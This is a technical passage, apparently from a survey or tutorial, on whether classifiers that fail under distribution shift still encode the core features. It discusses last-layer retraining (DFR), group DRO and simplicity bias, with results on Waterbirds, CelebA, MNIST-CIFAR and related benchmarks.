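Here *b* is the accuracy that a new head recovers on shifted data, and *s* is the gap that remains between the recovered accuracy and the original ID accuracy. (The name "linear head bias" has nothing to do with the constant w₀ in the head's formula.) When you add the two, acc_o(f, c_o) cancels:

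b + s = acc_i(f, c_i) − acc_o(f, c_i)

The right-hand side is the total drop, which anyone can measure without refitting. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% and an OOD head brings it back to 85%, then *b* is 25 points, *s* is 10 and the total drop is 35.

*b* and *s* would add up to the same total whatever number replaced acc_o(f, c_o), because that term cancels. Their sum is therefore no evidence that they separate the head from the features. Whether they do depends on how close the OOD head comes to the best linear head for those features. If the OOD head's accuracy is five points below the best head's, *b* is five points too small and *s* is five points too large.

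### What "effective robustness" originally meant

Shi and colleagues call the total drop "effective robustness" and attribute the term to Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. A footnote says that they negated the original definition to make it easier to understand, but the original is a different quantity, so negating it doesn't give the total drop.

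Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on the standard test set predicts accuracy on a shifted one very well. They fitted a trend β to the 78 models trained without any special robustness method, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy one expects from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. Effective robustness is the distance from that trend:

ρ = acc_o − β(acc_i)

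To show why a baseline is needed, they compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted set with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy but loses 14 points, against 5 for the first. Suppose ordinary models with standard accuracies of 80% and 90% reach 67% and 79% on the shifted set (these two baseline figures are invented). Then ρ, the shifted accuracy minus the baseline, is +8 points for the first model and −3 for the second.

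The negative of the drop, acc_o − acc_i, equals ρ only if β(x) = x, meaning that ordinary models lose no accuracy under the shift. All 78 ordinary models lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of the ImageNet test set. A model exactly on the trend has an effective robustness of zero however many points it loses. This difference doesn't affect *b* or *s*, but the two papers' "effective robustness" figures aren't comparable, and "total drop" is a safer name for what Shi and colleagues decompose.

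### The digit and the photograph

The clearest demonstration uses the MNIST-CIFAR dataset. Each image joins a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a small photograph of a car or a plane. In the ID data, 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a plane, but in the OOD data the pairing is random. The digit is much easier to recognise than the photograph, and a classifier can get every ID image right from the digit alone.

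Shi and colleagues trained the same kind of small network in three ways. Supervised training used the labels. Self-supervised training used no labels and made the features of two altered copies of an image agree. Autoencoders, also trained without labels, learned features from which a second network could rebuild the image. The OOD heads' task was to predict the label of the photograph. The table gives averages over the methods of each kind, and its first two columns can be calculated from the published values in the other three.

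| Backbone | ID accuracy, ID head | OOD accuracy, ID head | OOD accuracy, OOD head | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 99.8 | 51.3 | 86.1 | 34.8 | 13.7 |
| Autoencoder | 99.9 | 50.6 | 79.9 | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| Supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 47.6 |

With their original heads, all three kinds of backbone lose 48 or 49 points of accuracy on the shifted data and end up at about 50%, which is chance. Retraining the head on shifted data recovers 34.8 points, or 72% of the drop, for the self-supervised backbones, but less than one point for the supervised backbone. The self-supervised features therefore contain information about the photograph that a linear head can use, while the supervised features contain hardly any.

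The results for the digit confirm that the ID heads were using it. In the ID data the two labels always agree, so learning to predict one is the same as learning to predict the other. When Shi and colleagues scored the predictions against the digit's label on OOD data, the ID heads averaged between 98.0% and 99.7% accuracy, depending on the kind of backbone.

Shi and colleagues attribute the result to the training objectives. Once the digit predicts the label, learning the photograph as well doesn't help a supervised network, but it does help a method trained to capture the whole image. This is an extreme case because the correlation is perfect. Even Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the bird and background don't match, and a network can't classify those correctly from the background alone.

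### Reading the two numbers together

Neither *b* nor the accuracy of the OOD head is enough alone, as the four possible combinations show:

| | OOD-head accuracy high | OOD-head accuracy low |
|---|---|---|
| *b* large | The features suffice, and the ID head used them badly | Both are at fault, and a new head repairs only part of the failure |
| *b* near zero | The ID head already does well on shifted data | The features are at fault, and a new linear head can't help |

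On MNIST-CIFAR, the self-supervised backbones belong in the top left cell and the supervised one in the bottom right. A small *b* is a good sign in one column and a bad sign in the other, so readers can't interpret it unless the paper also reports the OOD accuracy.

Chance gives a floor for judging the retrained head's accuracy, and Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, provide a sensible ceiling. They ran a close relative of the OOD probe, in which the new head learns from the training domains and samples of the test domain together. They call this "cheating", although the head never trains on the images used to score it. The ceiling is the accuracy of a whole network trained with the same access to the test domain. If the linear head comes close to that network, better features would have gained little.

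A linear head might score well simply because the backbone has thousands of outputs, enough to learn almost any task regardless of what the backbone had learned. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested this possibility, by fitting the same kind of head to the features of a pretrained network before it had trained on the task. Those features did not reliably give good performance, so the number of features alone didn't explain the success on the trained ones.

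Another useful control is to retrain the head of a model that should not have the fault. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) applies the same logic to federated learning, in which many devices train one model on data that differ between them. It freezes the shared backbone and refits the head on 200 balanced images, 20 per class. It does the same to a model whose devices all had similar data. Any gain in that model would come from the refitting itself, not from repairing a biased head.

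*b* can also be negative, because a real OOD head is trained on a small sample and may do slightly worse than the ID head on the shifted distribution. With unlimited OOD data, the best linear head for that distribution would be at least as accurate there as the ID head, which is itself one of the candidates. On a version of Camelyon17 in which hospital and label agreed perfectly in training, one self-supervised method had a *b* of −2.2 with a margin of 4 points, which is best read as zero. Small positive values call for the same caution. In that experiment, the supervised backbone's *b* was 5.9, with a margin of 8. If *b* is negative by much more than its margin, the most likely explanation is a poorly fitted OOD head, and the experiment is then weak evidence about the features.

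The part of a failure that remains after the head is retrained may not all come from the features. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests whether classifiers recognise objects that appear without their usual neighbours. With the backbone DINOv3 frozen and a head trained in the standard way, the score was 23.9 points higher for objects with their usual neighbours than for those without. Pasting objects into other scenes in the head's training data cut the gap to between 6.0 and 9.2 points, depending on the method. The head therefore accounted for at least 17.9 points of the gap. The remaining 6.0 may come from the features, as the paper suggests, but a head trained on still better data might reduce it further. It is therefore an upper limit on the features' contribution, and only for the heads and data tried so far.

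### Why *s* does not measure the features alone

It is tempting to treat *b* as the head's share of the failure and *s* as the backbone's. The noisy-core example from the previous section shows why this is wrong. There the ID head, which uses both the bird and the background, scores 96.0% on ID data and 65.6% on a balanced OOD set. An OOD head fitted to plenty of balanced data learns to ignore the background, and scores 84.1%. This gives

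b = 84.1 − 65.6 = 18.5 points

s = 96.0 − 84.1 = 11.9 points

The bird feature is equally accurate on ID and OOD data, and the backbone fully represents it in both cases, yet *s* is about 12 points. These points come from the ID head's use of the background, which helped on ID data but can't help any head on the balanced set.

The next table shows this more clearly by changing only the ID correlation. The bird feature and its noise are the same in every row, and the OOD head always scores 84.1%.

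| Background matches label in ID data | ID accuracy, ID head | OOD accuracy, ID head | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1 | 84.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 88.8 | 78.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 96.0 | 65.6 | 18.5 | 11.9 |
| 99% | 99.0 | 54.8 | 29.3 | 14.9 |

The shift sensitivity *s* rises from 0 to 14.9 even though the features are equally good throughout. On MNIST-CIFAR, the digit raises ID accuracy to nearly 100% for every backbone, so *s* is roughly 100 minus the OOD-head accuracy and adds almost no information beyond that accuracy.

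One further measurement helps, and it requires no new training. Scoring the OOD head on the ID test data splits *s* into two parts:

s = [acc_i(f, c_i) − acc_i(f, c_o)] + [acc_i(f, c_o) − acc_o(f, c_o)]

The first bracket is the ID head's accuracy advantage over the OOD head on ID data, including whatever the ID head gains from the spurious feature. The second is the accuracy the OOD head loses between ID and OOD data. In the noisy-core example, the first bracket is 11.9 points, and the second is zero because the OOD head scores 84.1% on both ID and OOD data. If a new hospital's scanner blurred the tissue and made the core feature noisier, the second bracket would tend to be positive.

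A low *s* can also mislead, because a backbone with poor ID accuracy has less accuracy to lose. On FMoW, the autoencoders had the lowest shift sensitivity of the three kinds of backbone in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but also the lowest OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues measured distance from a trend because of this same confounding by standard accuracy. The accuracy of the OOD head is a more direct guide for choosing between backbones.

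A head trained on in-distribution (ID) data is a poor substitute for one retrained on shifted data. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked 15 frozen backbones for classifying blood cells, using heads trained on a single source dataset. All the linear heads scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on new images from that source. But the backbones' ranking on those images had a rank correlation of only 0.13 to 0.38 with their ranking on the most heavily shifted dataset. Varying the weight penalty over six orders of magnitude didn't fix this. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example did better, but its average correlation of 0.64 over the shifted datasets is still too low for choosing a backbone safely.

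## Do networks that fail on shifted data still contain the right features?

An easy way to test whether a network recognises a gull in front of a forest is to remove the forest from the image without changing the network.

### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper, which the ICLR conference published in 2023. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of four versions of Waterbirds, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. In three versions, the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. The fourth showed the birds on plain grey. They then tested every network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on grey ones, with these worst-group accuracies:

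| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, so the background predicted its training labels as well as the bird did. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary images but 94.0% on grey images, just 1.5 points below that of the network trained on grey images.

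This result came before any retraining. In the toy example from the first section, network A had only a background feature, so it would give every bird on a grey background the same score and put them all in one class. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Network B would classify every grey image correctly, because the background term would be the same for all of them and only the bird feature would change the score. The real networks behaved like B. Their original heads evidently gave the bird features enough weight to classify a bird on its own, but not enough to outweigh a conflicting background.

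The network in the last row of the table, trained on grey, could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scored only 75.2% on images with backgrounds, about the same as the network trained at 95%. An unfamiliar background can apparently disrupt recognition even without a learned correlation. The grey test therefore shows that the features represent the bird when nothing else is in the picture, but not that a linear head could still identify the bird with a forest behind it.

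Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training networks to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in the training data, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The networks learned both features whether they were trained to classify birds or backgrounds, so the original failure doesn't reflect a particular bias toward backgrounds.

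### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) tests the features on images with their backgrounds left in. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network by ERM, discard its head, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a balanced sample of the validation set. They keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others, which gives about 500 images on Waterbirds. They repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights.

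They compared the result with group DRO, which was then the standard method for protecting rare groups. Where ERM minimises the average loss, group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains on all the groups at once and gives each a weight that rises when that group's loss is high. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe combining it with strong regularisation, because a large network can memorise the rare examples, which brings even the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves the method nothing to correct. They also describe an optional term, C/√n_g, added to the loss of a group with n_g examples. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times larger for the smallest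 group than for the largest.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by mean accuracy weighted by the training proportions:

| | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

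A new head raised worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points on Waterbirds, 41.4 on CelebA, 8.8 on MultiNLI and 14.5 on CivilComments. These gains are *b* from the previous section, measured on the worst group with the network's own head as the ID head.

Mean accuracy fell by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 5 on CivilComments and 0.7 on MultiNLI. We would expect such a drop from the noisy-core example, since a head that stops using the background loses information that is right 95% of the time. Fitting 2,048 weights to a few hundred images probably adds some error too. Group DRO also lowered mean accuracy on all four datasets.

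On Waterbirds, a network trained on balanced backgrounds, with no correlation between background and bird type to learn, reached 91.9% accuracy on its worst group. That is a natural ceiling to compare with DFR, which reached 92.9% using a backbone trained at 95% correlation. The experiments used different training settings, so the one-point difference doesn't mean much, but better features could have added little.

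Accuracy with the original head was also a poor measure of the features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks under eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation. The networks' worst-group accuracies ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% with their original heads and from 88.0% to 93.1% with new ones. The network that had scored 24.1% reached 88.0%.

### Which group labels does each method need?

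ERM uses no group labels. Group DRO needs them for every training example, and also for the validation set, for tuning. DFR needs them only for the validation set, which is usually much smaller than the training set. However, DFR uses that set to fit the head as well as to tune it, so it trains on examples that group DRO uses only for tuning.

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran versions that use the same data as group DRO. In the simplest, they fitted the new head to a balanced subset of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was lower than group DRO's on every dataset, at 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments. The backbone had already trained on these examples, and its features for the exceptions it had memorised differ from its features for new exceptions. The difference is visible in a plot of the Waterbirds features.

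They avoided this problem by removing the minority groups from the backbone's training data and saving them for retraining the head. This also makes the test of the features harder, because the backbone is never trained on examples that break the correlation. On Waterbirds, its training images show only birds in front of the matching background.

| Backbone trained without minority groups | Worst-group accuracy, own head | Worst-group accuracy, new head |
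|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% |

On CelebA, the new head matched group DRO even though the backbone had never trained on a picture of a blond man. On CivilComments, the backbone trained only on toxic comments that mentioned an identity and non-toxic ones that didn't, yet a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 8.4% to 66.5%. On these benchmarks, a network evidently doesn't need training examples that break the spurious correlation to learn the core feature.

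### How much of this comes from pretraining?

All the networks in the tables above were pretrained. The image networks had learned to classify ImageNet, and the text networks were versions of BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. The image networks might therefore have learned the bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out either the pretraining or the training on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy with a new head, and with the original head in brackets where there was one.

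| How the backbone was trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9 (74.9) | 88.3 (46.9) |
| The dataset only | 53.9 (6.9) | 85.0 (39.8) |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from ImageNet. Training on Waterbirds added only 4.2 points, and a backbone trained on Waterbirds alone performed poorly even after head retraining. The dataset, with 4,795 images, may be too small to learn good features from. On CelebA, which is about 34 times larger, a backbone with no pretraining reached 85.0%, well above one trained only on ImageNet.

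CelebA is therefore better evidence than Waterbirds that ERM learns a core feature from data that also contains a spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits, with colour as the spurious feature. When colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images, the network scored 0% on the worst group with its original head and 80.4% with a new one. A network trained on data without the correlation scored 94.5%. The first network's features therefore contained most, but not all, of the information about the digits' shapes.

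Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found the same contrast with larger backbones. They tested ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. With a new head and no further training of the backbone, it scored 94.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds. Training the backbone on Waterbirds raised this to 94.3%. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are also classes in that version of ImageNet, so the result is hardly surprising, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features. On their other datasets, training the backbone on the target data helped every network they tested.

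### Does specialised training give better features?

Group DRO does much better than ERM on rare groups, and many researchers had taken such improvements as a sign of better features. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by fitting new heads to networks trained in both ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy came out as follows:

| Training method | Own head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
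| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 90.0% |

A lead of almost 22 points for group DRO turned into a deficit of about one. They repeated the comparison on CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments, FMoW and CXR-14, a collection of chest X-rays, and included two simpler methods that weight the loss by the size of the group or class. With new heads, no specialised method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points on any dataset. (The X-rays have no group labels for training, so only class weighting could be compared with ERM there.)

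The best group DRO networks gained nothing from a new head, except on FMoW, where the validation images come from later years than the training images, so fitting the head to them also adapted it to the shift in time. Networks from late in group DRO training often did badly on the worst group, but a new head recovered much of the lost accuracy. Both results fit the idea that group DRO mainly improves the head, and that stopping early protects the head more than the features. The CelebA experiments of Deng and colleagues, described in the previous section, also fit this idea, since heads fitted to balanced data did about equally well on ERM's and group DRO's features.

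Varying weight decay, which penalises large weights throughout the network, gave a similar result. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy with their original heads, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest with new heads. Choosing between these networks by their accuracy with the original heads would have meant discarding the best features.

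However, Waterbirds is a weak test of whether one training method learns better features than another. If an ImageNet backbone with no further training already reaches 88%, even a much better method has only a few points left to gain. The agreement on CelebA and FMoW is stronger evidence, because training on the target data makes a larger difference there. All of these comparisons concern methods that reweight the groups, so a different kind of objective might still improve the features. Izmailov and colleagues leave this question open.

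Results differed much more between backbones than between training methods. The comparison of backbones covered 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMoW and the X-rays, with varied architectures and pretraining. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy with a new head rose roughly linearly with in-distribution accuracy. The relation was much looser with the original heads. On Waterbirds, many networks with their original heads had a worst-group accuracy near 20%, regardless of their in-distribution accuracy.

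The type of architecture mattered less than its general quality. ConvNeXt Large, which isn't a transformer, reached 88.9% on Waterbirds with its own head when its pretraining included both versions of ImageNet. That nearly matched the 89.3% that had led an earlier study to credit vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with special robustness. A new head raised ConvNeXt Large to 97.2%. On CelebA, the best backbone reached 92.2%. Among ResNet-50s, those that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and FMoW. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet worked best, with self-supervised methods close behind.

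Results on two of the datasets are less encouraging. On FMoW, the best backbone with a new head correctly classified 50.6% of the images from the worst region. This beat the benchmark's leading score at the time, 47.6%, although the leaderboard methods hadn't trained on the validation set. But about half the images were still misclassified, so the head was not the whole problem. On the X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. New heads often brought no improvement there. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original heads already weighted the features correctly. But as the previous section explained, a small gain is equally compatible with features that limit any head.

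### Texture and shape

The benchmarks so far have two or three classes and one known spurious feature, apart from FMoW. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on all of ImageNet, where networks tend to classify objects by texture and people by shape. (They ran a related experiment on backgrounds in ImageNet, which a new head also made less influential.)

The standard test of shape bias uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of these images that the network classifies by shape. To weaken the link between texture and label, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new heads to the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 using Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the original textures replaced. They compared the results with networks that other researchers had trained from scratch.

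| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Same backbone, new head on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Same backbone, new head on both kinds | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network trained on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network trained on both kinds | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Retraining the head on stylised images alone raised shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60.0-point increase from training the whole network on them. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 10.9 points. The ordinary backbone represents some information about shape that its original head doesn't use, but a network that has to rely on shape from the start apparently learns much more.

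Retraining the head comes closer to matching full training when both methods use both kinds of image. It gains 9.2 points, compared with 13.3 for full training, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The remaining gap therefore depends on what the whole network is trained on as well as on the backbone being tested. When texture is still useful in half of the training images, even full training leaves the network relying mostly on texture.

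Fitting a new head on both kinds of images also raised accuracy on two other shifted test sets, from 23.8% to 27.2% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the objects, and from 39.8% to 40.7% on ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. Training the whole network on the same images reached 27.6% on ImageNet-R and 45.7% on ImageNet-C. The larger gap on ImageNet-C may arise because corruption damages the features themselves, and retraining the head can't restore information that the backbone has lost.

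### New domains

In domain generalisation, there may be no single spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether the head is still the main obstacle in this setting. They used the test from the previous section, training a new head on data that includes the test domain.

On several datasets from DomainBed, a standard collection for this problem, the new head improved on the best existing methods by about 10–15%. Unlike the new head, those methods had no access to the test domain, so the comparison is unfair, but it shows how much the existing features allow. A comparison with a whole network trained with the same access is more informative. The new head usually came close to that network and sometimes beat it, with a gap of about 5% on a few domains. A non-linear head might have done better, so the result is a lower bound on what the features can support.

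They then looked for a way to find a better head without labelled data from the test domain. Their method, domain-adjusted regression, whitens the features of each training domain separately and fits one head to all of them. It also requires the head to give every class the same probability at each domain's average feature vector, so that a shift in the average doesn't affect the prediction. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. On frozen features, the method consistently equalled or beat earlier ones. Several of those earlier methods had done no better than ERM at training whole networks, but often beat it when used only to fit the head. These results are further evidence that the head was the weaker part, and they don't depend on access to the test domain.

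### Which results held up?

Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, but three of them also wrote the original paper, so their work is more an extension than an independent check. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues in which DFR performed best on average among many methods on benchmarks where the spurious feature was unknown during training. In 2026, Deng and colleagues fitted balanced heads on CelebA that scored slightly below the 88.3% Kirichenko and colleagues reported, but showed the same kind of gain over ERM's own head.

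The April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender gives a much less favourable picture, under much harder conditions. They didn't rerun the original benchmarks. They trained small ResNet-18s from random weights on five image datasets, four of which came in two versions:

- Squares asks whether a small square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature.
- Smiling uses CelebA portraits with a watermark whose opacity predicts the label.
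- Blond is the usual CelebA hair-colour task.
- Camelyon17 uses tissue from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
- Follicles asks how mature an ovarian follicle is, and its size is the spurious feature.

Each network was trained on only 800 images, except on Follicles. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes, which left two minority groups of eight images each. In the asymmetric versions, the feature was unbalanced in only one class, which left one minority group. The validation set contained two images per minority group.

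Delzer and Bender retrained the head on images the backbone had already seen, because held-out data would have given DFR an advantage over the other methods. They used eight images per group, 32 in all. They also applied group DRO to the trained networks, updating every layer, although researchers normally use it from the start of training. The table gives worst-group test accuracies when the methods had the true group labels. The text below explains its last column.

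| Dataset | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
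| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

DFR helped substantially on some datasets and hardly at all on others. Each row comes from a single network, so small differences mean little. On the symmetric version of Blond, for example, the apparent loss of 2.4 points is four images in a test group of 165. DFR did best on Follicles, where the head was retrained on 93 images per group instead of eight.

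Reusing the training images probably caused much of the harm, and Delzer and Bender acknowledge that it put DFR at a disadvantage. On seven of the nine datasets, the network already classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones, so retraining the head on the 32 images could do little to correct its mistakes. On the other two, Follicles and the symmetric version of Smiling, the network had not memorised the rare images, and DFR made two of its three largest gains there.

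The last column helps show whether the features also contributed to the failure. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network's prediction changes. A second classifier, trained on unbiased data, stands in for a human expert and checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the network was responding to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. Delzer and Bender then retrained only the last layer on the enlarged dataset. In effect, CFKD is another form of last-layer retraining, with far more examples that break the correlation.

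On the symmetric version of Squares, DFR reached 4.8% and CFKD 88.3% with the same backbone. The features must therefore have represented the brightness of the small square in a form that a linear head could use, and DFR failed because of the data it had for fitting the head. The same reasoning applies to the asymmetric version of Smiling, where DFR reached 1.5% and CFKD 84.4%. These figures are good evidence that even a small network trained from scratch on 800 heavily biased images can learn the core feature, though Delzer and Bender use them only to rank correction methods.

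The evidence is weaker for the other datasets. On the symmetric version of Blond, neither way of retraining the head classified much more than half of the worst group correctly. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, both did worse than group DRO, which could also change the backbone. The features may be poorer in these cases, or the heads may still have lacked suitable data.

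## When are the features themselves at fault?

Retraining the head can't help if no weighted sum of the features separates the classes. Researchers have looked for such cases by training networks on data where two features predict the label, one easy to learn and one hard, and checking whether the networks learn the hard one.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

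In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, every example has 50 coordinates. The first is simple, the other 49 have five bands each, and any one of the 50 predicts the label perfectly. After training several kinds of network, they shuffled feature values between test examples to break the link to the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but neither accuracy nor the distribution of scores changed when they shuffled all the complex ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was missing, so they were capable of learning the complex ones.

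Shah and colleagues also created the original MNIST-CIFAR dataset of digits joined to photographs. Four large networks, including a ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, relied entirely on the digit, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shuffling tests only the network's output. If the backbone encodes the photographs but the head gives that information no weight, shuffling them doesn't change the output, just as if the backbone had never encoded them. These experiments therefore can't show whether the head or the features are at fault.

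Their theorem, which concerns a network with one hidden layer, does describe the features. The first input coordinate is +1 or −1 according to the label, the second is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, and the rest are noise. After a short period of training, the hidden units' weights on the first coordinate are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the second, where *d* is the number of coordinates.

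Retraining the head could only partly repair such a network. Each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The first coordinate has so much weight that it determines which units are active. For any fixed value of the first coordinate, every unit's output is therefore a linear function of the second, and so is any weighted sum of the units. A linear function can separate +1 from 0 and −1, but it can't separate 0 from both −1 and +1. If the classes are balanced and −1 and +1 are equally common, no linear head on these features can exceed 75% accuracy when the first coordinate no longer predicts the label.

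Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that much of the evidence for simplicity bias came from semi-synthetic datasets like MNIST-CIFAR, where features are easy to define. They define the bias more generally for networks with one hidden layer and show that it occurs in them.

### Decoding the neglected feature

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined the features directly by fitting linear decoders to frozen networks, much as the OOD probe does. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a decoder could read colour from a trained AlexNet almost without error, but shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was easier to decode than texture. The order was the same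 in ResNet-50.

Colour was also the easiest feature to decode in untrained networks with random weights, followed by shape and then texture. Some features that predicted the label perfectly were harder to decode after training than before. Colour was perfectly decodable from an untrained ResNet-50, so a high score for an OOD head doesn't prove that training taught the backbone anything about the feature. An untrained backbone is therefore a useful control for the OOD probe.

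In a second experiment, neither feature always matched the label. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. Half the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires the network to compute whether bits differ. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched in only 80%. Decoders could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and non-linear decoders did little better than linear ones.

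The features were at fault here even though the easy feature was often wrong, but the training set had only 256 examples, few enough that a network could memorise the ones where the easy feature was wrong. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) continues this work with similar images and with tasks that depend on relations between objects. As its title indicates, complexity is only one of several things that influence what a network represents.

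### The Dominoes experiments

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the same failure on the Dominoes image tasks. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. They trained ResNet-20s from scratch on versions in which the top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images. They then fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features, using a validation set with groups of equal size.

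When the correlation was perfect, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group in all three datasets. The new linear classifier still recovered the lower digit and the clothing with high accuracy, but it failed on cars and trucks. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, it recovered the core feature in all three datasets, nearly matching networks trained and tested on the bottom half alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues also blacked out the top half of the images, the same kind of test as replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with grey. They warn that a black half can still affect the prediction. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may classify the empty half as a 1 and still ignore the bottom. A classifier fitted to the features of complete images avoids this problem.

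These results show that a network can ignore a feature completely in its predictions and still represent it well. They don't contradict the results of Shah and colleagues, who tested MNIST-CIFAR only at 100% correlation and looked only at the network's output.

### Why perfect correlation matters

Much of this pattern is explained by how the loss weights examples. With the logistic loss, an example with margin *M* has a weight of 1/(1 + e^M) in the gradient. This weight is one half at the start of training, when every score is zero, and close to zero once the network classifies the example correctly and confidently.

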